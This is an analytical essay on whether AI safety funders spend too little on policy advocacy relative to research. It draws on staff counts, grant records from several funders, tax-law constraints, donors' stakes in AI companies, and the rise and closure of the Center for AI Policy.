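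Green-Lowe has no complaint about technical safety research, because companies will adopt most good technical ideas soon after someone invents them. Segerie trusts companies much less and cites a SaferAI rating in which the best company scored 35%. A company that copied the best practice found anywhere in the industry would have scored 59%. If Segerie is right, technical research also needs advocates to get companies to adopt it.

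### How much a wrong ratio would cost

A simple model can put rough numbers on the disagreement. It is only an illustration, and isn't Green-Lowe's. Let A be the number of advocates and R the number of researchers, and suppose the field's output, meaning useful changes in policy, is

A^a × R^(1−a)

The exponent *a* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much advocates matter. If the number of advocates rises by 1%, output rises by about *a*%. Doubling both groups doubles output. For a fixed total staff, output is highest when the fraction who are advocates equals *a*. Advocates were about 22% of Green-Lowe's total, so the split in 2025 was ideal only if *a* is about 0.22. The table shows how much output is lost by keeping that split if *a* is larger.

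| Value of a | Best division of 258 staff | Output lost under the 2025 split | Researchers who would add as much as one more advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 56 advocates, 202 researchers | None | 1 |
| 0.33 | 86 advocates, 172 researchers | 4% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 129 advocates, 129 researchers | 18% | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 206 advocates, 52 researchers | 54% | 14.5 |

A moderately wrong ratio does little harm. If advocates ought to be a third of the staff, the field loses only about 4% of what it could achieve. The loss becomes serious if advocacy is much more important than research. Green-Lowe considers the possibility that a good advocate is worth ten good researchers at present, in which case advocates should be about 73% of the staff. Segerie would like as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many, which would make advocates 50% to 75% of the staff.

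Changing to equal numbers could also be a mistake. If a is really 0.22, the change would lose about 16% of output, nearly as much as it would save if a were 0.5. The right ratio therefore depends on a, which nobody has measured.

In Green-Lowe's view, each additional advocate adds roughly the same benefit until there are enough of them, which is a reason to think a is high. Suppose that doubling the advocates doubles output, and that research works by making each advocate more effective. Then 3.6 researchers per advocate would be the right ratio only if doubling the number of researchers made every advocate about twelve times as effective. That is hard to believe, so a defender of the ratio has to argue that advocates soon run out of useful things to do.

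Advocates' accounts suggest that many basic conversations about AI haven't happened yet. In December 2024, Green-Lowe met staff from at least five congressional offices who were surprised that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a politician's district office wanted materials explaining what a data center is. Segerie has often heard that an institution was "already covered", only to find that someone had given one talk there in 2023. Both advocates have an interest in telling such stories, but others could easily disprove the shortage of conversations if it weren't real.

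Unmet demand doesn't prove that meeting it would change policy. Segerie cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, which found that ten-minute conversations at voters' doors, one of the best-tested methods of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Segerie infers that one meeting with an official achieves almost nothing and that advocates must keep coming back, which takes more staff. A skeptic could infer that the staff would do more good elsewhere. Some cases are encouraging. Samuel Buteau, working alone for the campaign group ControlAI in Canada, formed a cross-party group of members of parliament and set off a series of hearings on superintelligence. But Segerie chose this case because it went well, and a fair estimate of what advocacy achieves would have to include the campaigns that failed.

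Opposition complicates the model further. Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, more than all the researchers and advocates in the US count combined. A reader objected that lobbyists typically serve many clients and that several had represented both OpenAI and an AI safety group. Green-Lowe replied that the number measured only how many people might notice a bill. If a lobby achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size, a few extra advocates could be worth little and a few hundred a great deal, so no single value of *a* would describe both.

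Progress in AI may also change the right ratio. Segerie expects AI to speed up research more than persuasion, which would make human persuaders scarcer relative to the need for them. In the formula, however, doubling every researcher's productivity raises output without changing the best division of staff. Segerie's conclusion therefore holds only if more research can't make up for a lack of meetings. That is probably true for a legislator who has never discussed the subject with anyone.

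### The case for research first

The strongest defense of the old balance is that advocates need something worth advocating. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020 that for many policy goals it didn't know whether success would be good or bad in the long run, a problem it called "sign uncertainty". Berger and Oehlsen recall some of the doubts from that time in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Stricter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger or give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might make for a more cooperative world or leave too little time to test the technology. Open Philanthropy responded by funding academic research, new institutions and training.

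An example shows why this could be sensible. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Passing it without further research is worth 2 units on average. If research could first reveal which it would be, legislators could pass the law only when it helped, and the average would rise to 6. The research would add 4 units, twice the value of passing the law without it. Now suppose people are already 95% sure that the law is good. Passing it without further research is worth 9 units, and perfect research would add only half a unit. Someone whose confidence in the law grew this way could favor research in 2020 and advocacy in 2025 without any change in courage.

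Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, wrote in 2021 that it was hard to know which goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced colleagues, Muehlhauser found very little agreement even on whether slower AI progress would make catastrophe less likely. The advice to newcomers was largely to build skills and credibility so that they could be useful once the right course was clearer.

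The same account contains an admission that is awkward for the research-first case. Several people, Muehlhauser among them, had spent years trying to work out which goals were good, and it wasn't clear that they knew much more than before. Research that can't answer that question has little of the value in the example above. One reader instead thought hardly anyone had tried the obvious methods, such as listing possible goals and testing them against different futures. Late in 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* took roughly this approach, asking 229 knowledgeable people how they would feel about money going to each of 53 possible goals, and 107 replied. That effort suggests that uncertainty was not merely an excuse for avoiding politics.

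In *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world* (2022), Magnus Vinding writes about altruism in general rather than AI. He argues that people who want to help can easily discover a consideration that makes an apparently good action look harmful, and then perhaps another that reverses the conclusion again, so they can't trust their first choice until they have looked for the main considerations. He suggests that a dedicated altruist spend a year each on values, causes and methods, which would still take less than a tenth of a 40-year career.

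Vinding admits that people may study because it is comfortable, and calls this a "passivity bias". But people are also biased towards action, partly because visible effort shows others that they care, while slow research can feel like doing nothing. Critics who see only timidity in AI safety tend to overlook this bias towards action.

Vinding would give direct action perhaps a little over 20% of altruists' collective resources for now, close to the advocates' share in Green-Lowe's count. The two figures are only loosely comparable, though, because Vinding mainly wants people to examine their values and compare causes, and few of the governance papers Green-Lowe complains about do either.

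Another advantage of research is that it can be reused. Sixty advocates in several countries can cite the same finding for years, while a meeting with a congressional aide may have no lasting value once the aide changes jobs. This is a reason to do at least some research before hiring many advocates, but not to keep hiring more researchers, because one team can produce a finding that all sixty advocates use.

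### The proposals nobody took up

Green-Lowe agrees that AI safety was right to concentrate on research a decade ago, when the field was new, but thinks people now know enough to recommend policy. Green-Lowe compares this to biology, where Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, was in no position to draft biodiversity laws, but a modern biologist can recommend protecting wetlands. One such policy would require a company to consult somebody else, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model. Green-Lowe also argues against waiting, having estimated that even a bill with massive support in May 2025 might not change companies' behavior until October 2027, and that building such support first could push the date to 2030.

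By 2023, advocates had some expert agreement to work with. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports a survey of experts on 50 proposed practices for leading AI companies. On average, the experts agreed with every practice, and 98% supported outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities. That April, Muehlhauser wrote that much had changed since 2021 and listed 12 US policies he thought would probably help, including licenses for the most advanced models and a requirement to report incidents.

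Muehlhauser still called the list tentative, knew of no policy on it detailed enough to put into effect, and thought any of them might turn out to do harm. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that one, a requirement for security features on advanced chips, resembled a plan for a "complete surveillance society". So by 2023 the largest funder's own expert had a clearer idea of whether such policies would help or harm, but much of the design work remained, and outsiders didn't necessarily agree.

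Green-Lowe's best evidence is a list of eleven "orphaned" policies. Researchers had proposed them, but as far as Green-Lowe knew, nobody had developed them far enough for decision-makers to adopt. GovAI suggested in 2020 that AI companies promise to share extraordinary profits with the rest of humanity, but no one had written a clause a company could put in its charter. In 2021 the legal research group LawAI proposed a government promise not to prosecute AI companies under antitrust law for agreeing on safety standards, but nobody had drafted the letter for an official to sign.

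One reader replied that a healthy field should have a backlog, proposing far more policies than it drafts, because many promising ideas fail on closer inspection. The reader thought only four of the eleven policies were clearly beneficial, and that one of those wasn't urgent. Visas for foreign AI researchers might help spies, for example, and compulsory insurance might make companies more careless. Green-Lowe agreed that there should be five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, but objected to spending five or ten times as much effort on the ideas, because thinking of a policy should be much quicker than writing it out.

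Several of the orphaned policies are unfinished, and lobbyists couldn't finish them. CAIP wanted companies to carry insurance against AI disasters but never found a satisfactory figure for the minimum cover. Green-Lowe knew of no solid estimates of what it would cost to build monitoring features into chips. Filling both gaps takes research, though of a more practical kind than a survey of risks. Researchers can fill some other gaps only by talking to officials. CAIP had to decide which agency should enforce its model law, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology looked like a candidate. Its staff told CAIP that they had no interest in enforcing anything, which Green-Lowe doubts anyone would have learned from the academic literature.

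## What the grant records show

In 2025 a former employee of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), the Washington group Jason Green-Lowe ran, estimated that less than 3% of AI safety money pays for direct advocacy. The estimate is rough and comes from someone with an interest in the answer, but no funder seems to have published a better one.

### Building the 3% estimate

The estimator reviewed the main funders' public grant lists and judged, without a full calculation, that under 2% of the money went to direct advocacy. The true share is almost certainly higher, because the lists leave out individual donors and some funders warn that they may not report political grants. Allowing for these gaps, the estimator was 90% confident that the share was between 1% and 15%. Someone else who knew the funding well put it between 1% and 10%, with a best guess of 2.5%. Total spending was also uncertain, ranging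 from $400 million to $2 billion a year. At the estimator's middle guess of $800 million, a 2.5% share would be $20 million a year.

The range matters more than the headline figure. If advocacy gets 1% of spending, AI safety has hardly tried it, but a 15% share would be $120 million a year, and critics would have to argue about whether that was enough.

The estimate also defines direct advocacy narrowly, as roughly what 501(c)(4) groups do, which is mostly lobbying. This excludes a charity that briefs ministers and asks them for a particular law, although the people giving the briefings are advocates in the ordinary sense. The estimator expected a broader definition to give a higher and messier figure.

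The 3% is a share of all AI safety money, including technical research, while Green-Lowe's headcount covered only people working on governance in the United States, so the two results are closer than they look. If governance received a quarter of the $800 million, $20 million would be 10% of governance money. Technical researchers also need expensive computing, and AI companies bid up their salaries, so advocates' share of the money would be smaller than their share of the staff even if funders had no preference between the two groups.

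Green-Lowe's count of 55.75 full-time advocates allows a rough check on the $20 million figure, which works out to about $360,000 per advocate. That is a lot for a nonprofit job, even with rent and travel included, so $20 million is unlikely to be far too low for the United States in 2025.

### Coefficient Giving's billion dollars

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. In 2019, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research center at Georgetown University. The former CAIP employee found only one grant to a lobbying group in Coefficient Giving's public lists, a large one to Americans for Responsible Innovation. That group has the biggest team working on AI policy in Washington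 and also deals with harms that AI is already causing.

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building more than doubled to $351 million in 2025 and are on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Funding for technical research grew faster than the rest, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

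The largest grants Coefficient has announced are for research. Resolution, a new organization under Geoffrey Irving that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, received $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is getting $68 million over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four years. Staff approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first discussing it. The Resolution grant would pay for all of the field's direct advocacy for eight years at the spending rate estimated for 2025.

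These figures don't show advocacy's share of Coefficient's money, because they leave out policy work. Subtracting them from the total for Coefficient's whole AI fund doesn't give the policy budget either. Manifund, a platform for public donations, added up the fund's listed grants for 2025 in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) and got $324.3 million. That is $27 million less than Coefficient says it committed to technical safety, security and field-building alone, so the policy budget would come out negative. The Resolution and Redwood grants were also missing from the public database in November 2026.

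Coefficient Giving has taken some steps towards policy work. It hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". According to Manifund, a new organization could get from $200,000 to more than $200 million. An earlier call on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. *Request for Proposals*, a notice of that call, lists technical governance, policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis. The list doesn't mention lobbying or public campaigns, though a lobbying group might have fitted under "policy".

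Coefficient's work on other causes suggests that it doesn't dislike advocacy in general. In the early and mid-2010s, many academics believed that zoning rules made housing more expensive, but hardly anyone was organizing to change them. Alexander Berger, now Coefficient's chief executive, made small grants to the first campaigners, which were enough to make Coefficient the largest funder of the "Yes in my backyard" movement. Coefficient's farm animal program has mostly worked by getting companies to promise better conditions.

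The housing grants fit the rival explanation that funders back research until they know what to ask for. Researchers had already identified a cause and a remedy, but political pressure was lacking. In AI, Open Philanthropy was still unsure in 2020 whether many policies would help or do harm. But different staff ran the housing and AI programs, so the contrast might reflect their preferences as well as the evidence.

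### A sample of 25 grants

The sample used here is a run of 25 entries from Open Philanthropy's public grants database, mostly from around early 2025. Twenty-four of them list amounts, which total $27.9 million.

A grant counts as advocacy if its title includes the word "advocacy". It counts as field-building if its title mentions training, a fellowship, a competition or field-building, or if the recipient mainly trains people. Two policy grants count as unclear because their titles don't show whether the money paid for study or persuasion. The rest count as research.

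| Category | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 14 | $20.8 million | 75% |
| Advocacy | 2 | $2.9 million | 10% |
| Field-building | 7 | $2.3 million | 8% |
| Unclear | 2 | $1.9 million | 7% |

The advocacy grants are $2.32 million for Global Shield and $580,236 for Good Ancestors Policy, both for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. The unclear grants are $1.6 million in general support for SeedAI and $240,597 for an initiative on export controls for AI chips at the Institute for Security and Technology. If both unclear grants were for advocacy, advocacy's share would be 17%.

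Even 10% is far above the estimate of under 2% for public grants. The former CAIP employee may have missed these grants or left them out because they didn't look like 501(c)(4) lobbying. Both recipients also work on dangers other than AI, so some of the money probably had little to do with AI. The result also depends heavily on one grant, since advocacy's share falls to 2.3% without the one to Global Shield.

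Advocacy's share of the money is larger when compared with governance research alone. The sample includes $8.4 million for Oxford University's AI governance initiative and general support of GovAI, or $2.90 for every dollar of advocacy. Adding general support for Epoch AI and a grant for research on AI trends at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both of which policymakers might use, raises the figure to $5.60. Green-Lowe's ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate lies between the two. The sample is small, so the match could be chance, but it suggests that much of the gap between a 3% share of money and a 22% share of staff comes from counting technical research.

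Grant titles are an imperfect guide to how the money is used. General support for GovAI could pay someone to lobby a minister, and an "advocacy" grant could pay for a research report. A better study would have two people independently classify each of several hundred grants, using the recipients' accounts of what they did.

### Other funders

The grant records show that some funders avoid advocacy and others don't. If they all avoided it, the cause would probably be something they all faced, such as the law or a lack of good applicants.

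The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and has several times supported lobbying groups, including CAIP, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Manifund lists liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches among Tallinn's priorities. Governments would need to impose most of these.

In 2025 SFF recommended $34.3 million in 88 grants, about $29 million of it for work on AI. Its main 2026 round came to $63.1 million in 115 grants, more than twice the top of its forecast. Nearly half the money went through a "Freedom" track for which SFF had expected only $2 million to $4 million. It isn't possible to tell from the track names how much went to advocacy, and nobody seems to have classified the grants.

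Moskovitz contributed $29 million to SFF's 2026 round. Someone who classified the round's grants could compare how SFF and Coefficient spend money from the same donor. If SFF gave a much larger share of his money to advocates than Coefficient does, Coefficient's staff and procedures would be a likelier cause of any tilt towards research than Moskovitz's own views.

SFF has also become more careful about controversial grants. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that the 2026 process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some recommended applications had not gone ahead. When people disagree about whether a proposal would do good or harm, SFF now asks a panel of outside organizations for advice, though the panel has no veto. These proposals need not involve advocacy, but people often disagree in this way about lobbying plans.

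The Future of Life Institute is harder to judge from its grants because it does much of its advocacy itself and has its own 501(c)(4). Its grants don't include what it spends on its own lobbyists. The eight grants for 2025 total only $7.1 million. The largest were $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1.95 million for IASEAI, an association for safe and ethical AI. The media company HITRECORD received $1 million. The institute has paused its fellowship for PhD students while it reconsiders the program, but it still pays people to make online content about the dangers of AI.

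Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, does not fund 501(c)(4) groups. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five AI grants totaling just under $1.2 million. About two-thirds of the money was for testing AI models or making test results easier to compare. Another $100,000 went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for opinion polls, press work and coordinated messages in defense of the UK's AI safety institutions. That grant clearly funds an attempt to persuade people, but a count of 501(c)(4) grants would miss it. A further $301,600 went to Future Matters, which helps about 130 organizations coordinate their responses to events such as the release of a powerful new model.

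The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small grants to people and new projects, doesn't seem to have funded any 501(c)(4) groups. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and its parent organization closed it in August 2026. The outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. This suggests that the managers were sometimes more willing to fund work close to policy than the institution was. But policy was only one of three sources of friction, and the managers did not say how many such grants they lost.

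| Funder | Recent AI safety giving | Advocacy visible in public records |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025, excluding policy | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Global Shield, Good Ancestors Policy |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $63.1 million in the 2026 main round, for all causes | Several lobbying groups, including CAIP and Encode |
| Future of Life Institute | $7.1 million in grants for 2025 | A grant to Encode; also lobbies directly |
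| Founders Pledge | $1.2 million in the first half of 2026 | $100,000 for polling and communications |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million in 2025; closed in 2026 | No 501(c)(4) grants found |

Other large funders publish too little to compare. Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025 but doesn't seem to list most of its grants. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants to help society withstand AI's risks, but by November it had not published a list. The missing grants may be for research rather than political work, as was the Resolution grant missing from Coefficient's database.

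### What the law prevents

Institutions face stricter limits than individual donors, who lose only the tax deduction when they give to a lobbying group. A charity that gives too much to 501(c)(4) groups can lose its own tax status. Foundations, company matching schemes and donor-advised funds often cannot give to such groups at all. (Donor-advised funds are accounts that let people take a deduction now and choose a charity later.) The former CAIP employee estimated that these restrictions rule out about 38% of American giving.

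If the law were the main obstacle, funders would avoid only lobbying and would still pay charities for plenty of public speaking, press work and briefings. Funders have supported persuasion, as with Global Shield and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, but there are too few such examples to show a general pattern.

SFF's support for lobbying groups also suggests that the law leaves funders some choice. The comparison with American donors isn't quite fair, because Tallinn is Estonian and may have less use for a US tax deduction.

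In October 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, set up a fund to which it plans to commit 5% of its shares, if stockholders approve. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company chose a limited liability company over a 501(c)(3), avoiding the charity rules, so that it could give in different ways. It still promised that none of the shares would pay for lobbying or political giving in any country. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid accusations of disguising corporate lobbying as charity. Whatever the reason, looser tax rules would not have freed this money for advocates.

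Wealthy people can also make political gifts personally, and these don't appear in a foundation's records. The New York Times, as quoted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, describes Moskovitz as one of the country's biggest Democratic donors. Most of that giving may have nothing to do with AI. But a donor who wanted to influence AI policy through elections would have good reason to give personally, and a search of grant databases would miss those gifts.

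### Scarce time and few applicants

Coefficient Giving says a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its impact. A grantmaker can spend that time enlarging an organization that already works well or helping to create a new one. Coefficient Giving's chief executive writes that new organizations take far more work per dollar at first, though they can have more impact later.

This favors research even if grantmakers like advocacy just as much. Suppose a grantmaker has time for 20 grants a year, and a typical research grant is $5 million while a typical advocacy grant is $1 million. If the grantmaker makes ten of each, advocates will receive only a sixth of the money. If the grantmaker wants to move as much money as possible, all 20 grants will go to research.

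The sums in this example are invented, but the pressure it illustrates is real. Coefficient encourages its grantees to plan for larger computing budgets and salaries competitive with those at AI companies. Redwood can spend $70 million usefully in two years, while a lobbying group with a dozen staff would struggle to do so. A funder that grows quickly by expanding the organizations it already funds also tends to preserve its original mix of research and advocacy.

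Coefficient says it puts impact ahead of moving money, and it now tries to create organizations where it sees gaps. Limited staff time is therefore only a partial excuse, because staff still choose which gaps deserve the extra work.

A lack of applicants could produce the same grant records. The former CAIP employee said that most AI safety advocates have at least ten years' experience. Some people told the estimator that the field might lack advocates whom funders could trust, rather than money. Open Philanthropy seemed willing to consider proposals for an organization that would train more such advocates.

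But people decide whether to apply partly by guessing what funders want. A congressional aide who believes AI safety funders dislike lobbying is unlikely to give up a salary to write a proposal. The funder could then truthfully say that few good advocates had applied.

Rejection rates would help show whether lobbying receives few grants because few people apply. If a funder received 100 research proposals and ten lobbying proposals of similar quality, and funded 30 and three, the gap would reflect a shortage of lobbying applicants. If it funded 30 and none, that shortage would not fully explain the gap. No funder seems to publish such figures, so critics rely on single cases such as CAIP, which most large funders declined to support.

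### Stakes in AI companies

Some people suspect that AI safety donors avoid advocacy because strict laws would hurt companies they have a stake in. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and an observer on its board. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president.

Critics mostly worry that having friends and money in a company affects how these donors see it. Few accuse them of simple greed, since Moskovitz is giving away most of the fortune. Donors with such ties may sincerely believe that AI companies can behave responsibly, hire staff who agree, and conclude that lobbying for strict rules is premature, all without thinking about share prices. The former CAIP employee doubted that profit mattered much, but thought some major funders trusted the companies in this way.

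Tallinn is the clearest evidence against a simple financial explanation. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied up in AI. Yet Tallinn's fund has supported groups that lobby for strong AI laws, and Tallinn wants speed limits on the technology. A large stake in AI evidently doesn't stop a donor from paying for advocacy, though it could still influence other donors.

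In the article that Jacobine quotes, a spokesman for Moskovitz and Tuna says that they moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The spokesman would not name the nonprofit. If it funds causes the couple care about, they still have a charitable reason to want the shares to do well. Moskovitz also told the newspaper that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

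Coefficient adopted a broader rule in October 2026. It had begun investing in for-profit companies working on AI safety and biosecurity, which could have given it a financial interest in the policies its grantees promote. By default, it now gives any shares it receives to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the transfer is immediate, so neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures keeps a stake. Coefficient expects the investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, according to Manifund.

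The rule removes one possible conflict before it becomes large. It doesn't explain or justify earlier grants, and it covers only Coefficient's own investments, not its donors' fortunes, which may soon matter more. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic executives and predicts it will be one of the two main channels for new giving by people who got rich from AI. The Next Web points out that the money comes from the same few companies whether founders, employees or the companies themselves give it.

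These donors might fund advocacy generously, especially if they have seen the dangers at work. But a grantmaker who hopes to advise them has a reason to be careful about campaigns against the donors' former employers, even if the grantmaker owns no shares in those companies. Astralis, a foundation based in the UK and Sweden, avoids this problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. By August 2026 it had raised more than $60 million for the year, about a sixth of what Coefficient committed in that month alone.

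## Why funders turned down the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) opened in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It closed two years later because it had run out of money and most of the large AI safety funders had turned it down.

Most of the public evidence comes from two people with a stake in the matter, and funders have said much less. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's director, began writing about its troubles in May 2025 as part of an appeal for donations. Tristan Williams, a research fellow there, wrote *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025) after it closed and hopes somebody will start a successor. Williams is the former employee who estimated that advocacy gets 3% of the money.

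### Two years in Washington

CAIP wanted Congress to pass laws binding every American company that develops the most advanced AI. Its main document was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which it published in April 2024 and revised a year later to appeal more to Republicans. The bill would make these companies hire private auditors, and a small federal office could block a release if it found an audit inadequate. Groups of people could sue over an AI disaster that cost them at least $1 billion. Wholesalers would have to report large sales of specialized chips, and the government would get emergency powers over AI systems that escaped human control.

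CAIP did not ask for a ban or a pause. According to Green-Lowe, mentioning either to congressional staff drew blank stares and quickly ended the meeting, while mentioning mandatory audits led to invitations to come back.

CAIP's staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices, most of them in the second year. Eight briefings reached more than 150 congressional staff, and in February 2025 CAIP brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate the dangers of AI. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. The edits included wider powers for a safety office and financial independence for safety officials. None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. He follows Washington custom in not naming the offices, so outsiders can't judge how much the edits mattered.

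CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only group listed as endorsing a bill that would have spent $5 million helping sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers. In CAIP's closing newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus lists eight endorsed bills that Congress never passed, on subjects from whistleblowers to the tracking of exported chips.

Williams says nobody really knows whether the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) did any good. CAIP was preparing for a crisis, when legislators would want a finished bill and someone they already trusted to explain it. Green-Lowe thinks the AI safety field missed such an opening in spring 2023, when warnings about AI alarmed Congress and the field had neither a policy to offer nor a network of lobbyists. A group with this purpose is hard to evaluate after two quiet years because its preparations haven't been tested.

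### How the money ran out

In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour call. Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to recruit an employee but only about one hour to raise the money for that employee's annual pay, so CAIP hired as fast as it could find suitable people. It reached its full staff of ten in January 2025. Its budget was about $1.6 million a year, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance.

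Then CAIP's funding fell by more than half. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, an earlier backer, was planning to restrict its funding for lobbying groups. Green-Lowe lists eight others who declined: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, the research institute MIRI, the writer Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang. The list may be slightly unfair to Manifund. Someone there replied that Manifund hadn't spoken with CAIP before, and offered to pass on at least $50,000 if donors gave that much through its website.

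By May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left, a little more than a month's spending. Green-Lowe thought it couldn't sensibly shrink, since two lobbyists were already covering 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. One reader of the funding appeal gave $10,000, enough to run CAIP for about two days. In June, Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that CAIP had shut down for lack of funding.

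### What the funders said

Open Philanthropy sent the fullest explanation, which Green-Lowe published. The funder admired CAIP's thinking on policy and said the group's lobbying record was better than it had first thought. But it doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes" and considered the group better at developing policy, which an ordinary charity could do. It also said lobbying groups had to clear an "especially high bar" because political sensitivities and tax rules made money for them scarce.

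The largest funder thus acknowledged holding lobbying groups to a special standard. This supports part of the critics' complaint, though a shortage of money alone could produce such a standard. If only a few donors will pay for lobbying, the groups must compete for limited funds, and good ones will be turned down even if every grantmaker likes lobbying.

Other funders gave CAIP less explanation. Longview thought it was doing good work but had more promising policy projects than its donors could fund. One SFF adviser had mainly deferred to people in Washington. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter in March 2024, but two of its managers later gave Green-Lowe their own views. One, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, thought that political advocacy was generally unpromising and that CAIP's results were disappointing. The other worried that CAIP was blurring the difference between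 unreliable software and AI that might kill everyone, and that it would become less frank to gain influence. The donor who gave $10,000 suspected instead that funders were nervous about a group that spoke so openly about extinction.

At least one major donor tried to estimate how much good CAIP's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe thought this method should have favored CAIP, whose laws were unlikely to pass but would do far more good than most if they did. But the estimate depends on very small probabilities. A modest bill that would do 2 units of good and has a 50% chance of passing is worth 1 unit. A sweeping bill that would do 100 units is also worth 1 if its chance is 1%, but only a tenth as much if its chance is 0.1%. Nobody can reliably tell those two chances apart, so careful, unprejudiced grantmakers could differ tenfold in their estimates of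 CAIP's value.

Open Philanthropy's staff had also posted on web forums about advocacy before the refusal. One staff member, writing in a personal capacity, said that CAIP was doing good work and improving quickly, but that Open Philanthropy should not fund every advocacy project the staff member found exciting. This person thought it mattered most that people did advocacy well, ideally after long experience in places like Congress, and feared quick victories won with bad arguments. The staff member also said that an increasingly hostile environment limited how candid Open Philanthropy could be about its reasoning.

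In the forum series *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, but credited most concrete progress to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. Muehlhauser thought public argument could do only so much while the evidence remained unclear. Elsewhere in the series, Muehlhauser said that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for right-of-center policy groups, but that strong proposals were lacking. A critic replied that Open Philanthropy seldom met the people who could do such work, and was likely to misjudge projects that might affect its main donor's reputation. CAIP worked with both parties, so this exchange applies to it only by analogy.

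Green-Lowe objects most to the vagueness of the refusals. In an earlier job, Green-Lowe helped award money for homelessness services using a published points system that gave a program up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised. Green-Lowe wants AI safety funders to do something similar. One grantmaker objected that advocates might hold hundreds of useless meetings if funders counted meetings. Green-Lowe replied that funders could score the quality of meetings too. Williams has a different complaint, that funders already prefer groups with quick, concrete results and so neglect ambitious advocacy, and a points system could easily make that worse.

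### CAIP's own failings

When Williams began writing about the closure, funders seemed to have rejected CAIP because they broadly opposed advocacy. Several people familiar with the funding disagreed, saying that the main reason was CAIP's own shortcomings. They did not cite general opposition to advocacy or fixed quotas. Williams came to think that CAIP's mistakes had mattered more than they had seemed to from inside the organization, and that most funders would support advocacy if it met a very high standard. Other advocacy groups had, after all, started without obvious trouble raising money.

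The mistake people mentioned most was hiring too quickly. CAIP lacked technical expertise and put people in the wrong jobs. A reorganization helped but left some staff in roles that didn't fit. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early. One gave Williams three reasons: Congress seemed less likely to pass major legislation within a few years, the team wasn't exciting, and advocacy didn't suit them. A funder could take this as a warning about CAIP or about lobbying in general.

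Williams's change of mind carries some weight, because a loyal former employee had good reason to blame the funders. But Williams took little part in fundraising and doesn't name the people who supplied the new explanation, some of whom may work for funders or depend on them.

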